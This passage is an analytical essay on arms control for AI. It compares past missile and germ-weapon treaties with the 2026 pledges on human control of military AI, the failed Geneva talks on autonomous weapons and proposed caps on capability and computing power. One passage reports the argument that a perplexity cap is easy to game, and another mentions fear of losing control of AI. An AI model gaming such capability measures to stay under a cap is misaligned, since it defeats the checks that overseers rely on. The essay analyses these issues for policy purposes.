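The same talks failed to limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the United States had already tested. In 1970, the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, which would have left the Soviet Union without working warheads of this kind. It also insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, so that it could catch up. Each side proposed a limit that suited its own position in the race. The Soviet Union deployed such missiles a few years later, and Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

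### A ban that one side ignored

In April 1972, the two countries had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons completely. President Nixon had given up the American program in 1969. His advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and he didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States was therefore content to go without them whatever the Soviet Union did.

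Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons, and they secretly expanded their programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned them. Much of the work took place within Biopreparat, an organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, three years after a senior scientist from the programme had defected to Britain.

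The convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects cheating can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of checks may have encouraged the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991. Diplomats later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets.

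A secret AI programme would resemble Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's covert biological weapons programme, more than a missile field, because it could use ordinary-looking buildings, civilian staff and equipment with a legitimate purpose.

### Human decisions over nuclear and other attacks

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither can verify that the other is keeping it, because no government will let a rival examine its launch procedures.

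This matters less than it would for germ weapons, because each leader already has strong reasons to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi leads a party that insists on commanding the army. American policy gives the decision to the president, and in 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for it. Each side also wants the other to follow the same rule, since a faulty Chinese program could destroy American cities and a faulty American one could destroy Chinese cities. Their reasons differ, but neither would gain much by cheating.

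A government that feared a first strike might be tempted to automate part of its nuclear launch process. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, which could help pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision. As AI makes hidden weapons easier to find, China has more reason than the United States to consider a similar system, because its arsenal is smaller. The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches also doesn't prevent governments from using AI to select the information a leader sees. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would technically be in control, but might not have time to check whether the warning was correct.

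The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers far more and is less clear. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second might cover only a decision to start a bombing campaign. These are Bessent's words from a television interview, so Beijing may understand the agreement differently. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

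Even the broad version might change little, because both armies could honestly report that a human was involved, however little time that person had for each decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites media reports that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of 20 splitting the work would have 72 seconds for each.

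The narrow version is still worth having. Neither government wants software to start a war over Taiwan, whatever it wants for the island.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, 128 countries failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within one year.

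Russia opposed negotiations most firmly. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The most detailed account of the final night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by 3.30 both were gone. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028.

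Russia looks deadlocked. A treaty might restrain Ukraine's autonomous drones as well as its own, but Russia evidently prefers to keep the weapons.

The United States was more cooperative but also opposed binding rules. It argued that existing humanitarian law was enough and proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. It would no doubt like China to have fewer autonomous drones for a war over Taiwan, but apparently is not willing to have fewer itself in return.

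China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny, summarising *The Guardian*, lists it among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. But in a 2022 paper to the same forum, Beijing defined an autonomous weapon as "unacceptable" only if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, operates with no human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost no army would want such a weapon. A ban based on that definition would not cover China's drone swarms as long as an operator could recall them.

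Beijing could also support a protocol knowing that Russia would block it. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports a campaign group's count of 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozent against, but some of the 130 may also expect others to block the rules. A treaty negotiated outside the convention would be a better test of their support, because no country could veto it. Supporters of a ban on landmines took that route in 1997, and China, Russia and the United States all stayed out.

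Checking compliance would be hard even if all three joined. An operator may be able to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one with a software update. To rule this out, an inspector would need to read the code, which would also show the inspector how to jam or deceive the drone.

### Caps on what AI can do

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. AI labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The measure they suggest, which came from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were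 choosing among eight equally likely ones.

The yardstick has one large advantage for arms control. Like the sensor at the missile factory, it would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, because a lab could run the test itself and report a single number. But the number wouldn't prove that the lab had tested its best model.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Capping it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and could make it much better at hacking or research while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

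Altman and Brockman proposed a deal between labs, but a cap that left out Chinese labs would be hard to sustain in Washington, and one that included them would require the leader to give up more. If the cap were set at today's frontier, American labs would have to stop at once, while Moonshot could continue until it caught up, which would take roughly three months at the current pace. A government that wants primacy would lose its lead, a much greater loss than for a government that wants AI in every factory. Beijing might therefore accept a cap set at the American level, but would have reason to reject one that also kept China behind the United States.

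A cap would suit Washington only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead. Even then, the country that is behind might race alone, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is more likely if that country expects its rival to do the safety work, and some Chinese labs reportedly expect this.

### Caps on computing power

Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, and the largest data centres are visible from space. But different rules would favour different countries if, say, the leader had 10 units of computing power and the follower had 2.

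| Rule | Leader has | Follower has | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 10 | 2 | Fivefold |
| Both cut by half | 5 | 1 | Fivefold |
| Neither may exceed 4 | 4 | 2, rising to 4 | Twofold, then none |

The leader would prefer the first rule and the follower the third. Japan faced a similar choice at the Washington naval conference in 1922, and accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, which gave Japan more security at home. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

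A modern version might limit the size of training runs but not the computing power used to run finished models. China could then put more chips in its factories and hospitals while the United States kept some of its lead at the frontier. Such a limit depends on the two sides wanting different things. If Beijing cared as much about the frontier as Washington does, it would have no reason to accept second place.

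An agreement that restricted one use of AI chips but allowed another would be difficult to enforce. The same chips can often do both jobs, so inspectors would have to know what a data centre was computing as well as how big it was. A fixed cap on computing power also weakens as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a model built within the cap could match one that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the cap was set.

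Washington also has less reason to negotiate because its export controls already limit China's computing power without limiting that of the United States. It would have reason to accept a mutual cap only if that served the United States better than the current one-sided limit.

### Which limits different goals allow

Each government would usually welcome a limit on its rival, so the important question is whether it would accept the same limit itself. The answers below are judgments based on the evidence so far.

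| Limit | Would Washington accept it for itself? | Would Beijing accept it for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes | Yes |
| Humans decide on major military action | Yes, if "major" stays vague | Probably, on the same condition |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | No | Only very narrow ones |
| Cap on capability | Only if it fears AI more than China | Probably not below the American level |
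| Cap on training runs | Not while export controls work | Perhaps, in return for chips |

The nuclear pledge can survive almost any difference in goals, because each leader would keep it for their own reasons. A cap on training runs needs the rival powers to have different goals. Rules on autonomous weapons are failing because the American and Chinese armed forces want much the same advantage in a war over Taiwan, and Russia wants it now in Ukraine. If Beijing came to want the most advanced AI as badly as American labs do, caps on capability and computing would probably fail for the same reason, unless both governments became more afraid of the AI than of each other.
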